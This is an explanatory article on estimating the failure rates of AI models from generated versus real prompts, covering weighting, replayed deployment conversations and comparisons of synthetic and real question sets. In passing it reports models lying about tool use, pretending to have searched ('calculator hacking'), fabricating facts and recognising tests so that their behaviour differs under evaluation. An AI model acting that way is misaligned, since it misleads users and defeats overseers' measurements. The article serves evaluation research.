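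Filtering after sampling is easier to overlook. Evaluators routinely delete near-duplicates, and short plain questions resemble one another more than long ones do. If a filter removes half of the plain questions, 10 plain and 80 elaborate ones remain from every 100. With the old weights, the estimate becomes (45 × 1% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 55, or 1.7%. The evaluator can correct this by recording what share of each group survived and dividing that group's weight by it. This correction isn't possible when the selection depends on the target's answers, as in Rainbow Teaming, or when a second model rewrites the drafts, as in BARE and critique refinement. The probability of the final text then depends on every draft that could have led to it, and nobody can add those up. Evaluators should therefore send a suite meant for estimating rates to the target as sampled, and do any cleaning through the weights.

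An error in the model of users changes the estimated failure rate. If callers actually write 70% plain and 30% elaborate questions, the rate in the example is 2.2% instead of 1.4%. Users also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared the data that developers train chat models on with the prompts people send after release, and found that models performed worse when the differences were larger. The helpline's 200 questions may describe last winter's callers well but next summer's badly, so she should at least report the estimate for several plausible mixes.

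### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to their users' conversations can avoid weighting. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
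2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a judge model count each known kind, and take the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The conversations had no names or account details and came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The team froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though it had improved the method after the model's release. OpenAI also used the approach for the safety report on GPT-5.5, having that model rewrite the last answer in recent conversations with GPT-5.4.

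Over 60 pairs of release and misbehaviour, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so assuming no change would also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. In the preregistered comparison, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but not on average.

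| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful for misbehaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where its prediction was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 cases. It also predicted the direction of such changes better than OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation was right in 12 cases (92%) and *Challenging Prompts* in 7 (54%), but there were only 13 cases. Three of the six misses by *Challenging Prompts* concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer on the test, so it could not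 predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and *Challenging Prompts* in 7. The comparison still illustrates the difference between the two uses of a test, since OpenAI had chosen the challenging prompts for the failures they caused.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations, which ruled out the mix of users as a cause. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even with the right prompts, then, a medication suite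 sent to a bare model could give a wrong forecast if the pharmacy's own system gives the model a drug database.

Replayed conversations also did much better on evaluation awareness, the target's ability to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared them with six traditional sets of tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to provoke scheming. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from every traditional set as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. On the alignment tests, between 62% and 76% of transcripts contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen, against 0.12% in real use. Replayed conversations had rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. None of the traditional sets had been made more realistic with a method such as critique refinement, so the gap between replayed conversations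 and the best generated tests is probably smaller.

A target that suspects a test can behave worse than it would in real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that reasoned most about what was expected of them in a test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The failure rate on a recognisable test can therefore be too high as well as too low, and weighting the prompts by their wording does not correct for this.

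Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

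For the helpline, the evaluator can do the same by sending the target her 200 real questions. At a failure rate of 1.4%, the standard error would be 0.83 points, not much larger than the 0.64 points from 1,000 weighted generated prompts, and the estimate wouldn't depend on weights that could be wrong. She would still need generated prompts to test for failures too rare to appear in 200 questions. Replaying more conversations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is also importance weighting but starts from real prompts.

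### Comparing generated and real questions directly

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, September 2026) shows how far a failure rate on generated prompts can be from the failure rate in use. The study tested a chatbot that answers students' questions at a Warsaw university by looking up faculty web pages. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the pages, and collected 322 questions that 89 students had recently needed answered. They tested whether the chatbot found the right page, not whether it was safe.

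| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Different pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions on the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions that no single page answers | 0% | 49% |
| Right page among the first five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row compares three versions of the search software. The version that did best on generated questions, which was also the slowest, found the right page for 52.7% of the students' questions, while a simpler one reached 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversed ranking, but the gap is three questions out of the 165 that had a right page. It's safer to say that a clear advantage on generated questions disappeared on real ones.

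Weighting by topic would not have closed the gap. The generated questions included none on the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions, but scores were also lower on the students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared. The students asked about different topics and also worded their questions in ways that were harder to answer. Survey answers may be shorter than what people type to a chatbot, so the difference in length may be exaggerated. Kucia and Gawlik propose a check that takes little effort, which is to collect 50 to 100 questions from intended users before release and compare them with the generated ones.

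Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores, so it also makes sense to compare the scores. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging generated tests of AI agents that use software tools, includes two such checks. Both run several models on the real test and the generated one. *Task Difficulty Difference* is the average absolute gap between a model's success rates on the two tests, and should be small. *Ranking Divergence* is, despite its name, the correlation between the two tests' rankings of the models, and should be close to 1.

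Suppose three targets fail on 1%, 2% and 4% of the helpline's real questions and on 4%, 6% and 10% of the generated ones. The gaps are 3, 4 and 6 points, an average of 4.3, while the ranking correlation is 1. The suite would be good enough for choosing a target but overstate the targets' failure rates by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found a milder version of this pattern with knowledge questions. Model rankings on generated and human-written questions had a correlation of 0.91, while model accuracies had a correlation of 0.74.

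A test can change a lot and still rank models in the same order. In one of SynAE's experiments, software blanked out a growing share of the words in each task and a language model filled them in again. The tasks became less like the originals and the pattern of tool use changed, but the ranking hardly changed because the stronger models stayed ahead. SynAE's three test models had 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and almost any test would rank models that different in size the same way. An evaluator who uses the ranking check should include targets of similar strength. She should also run the difficulty check on failure rates for each topic, since a suite can have the right average even if it is too hard on missed doses and too easy on herbal remedies.
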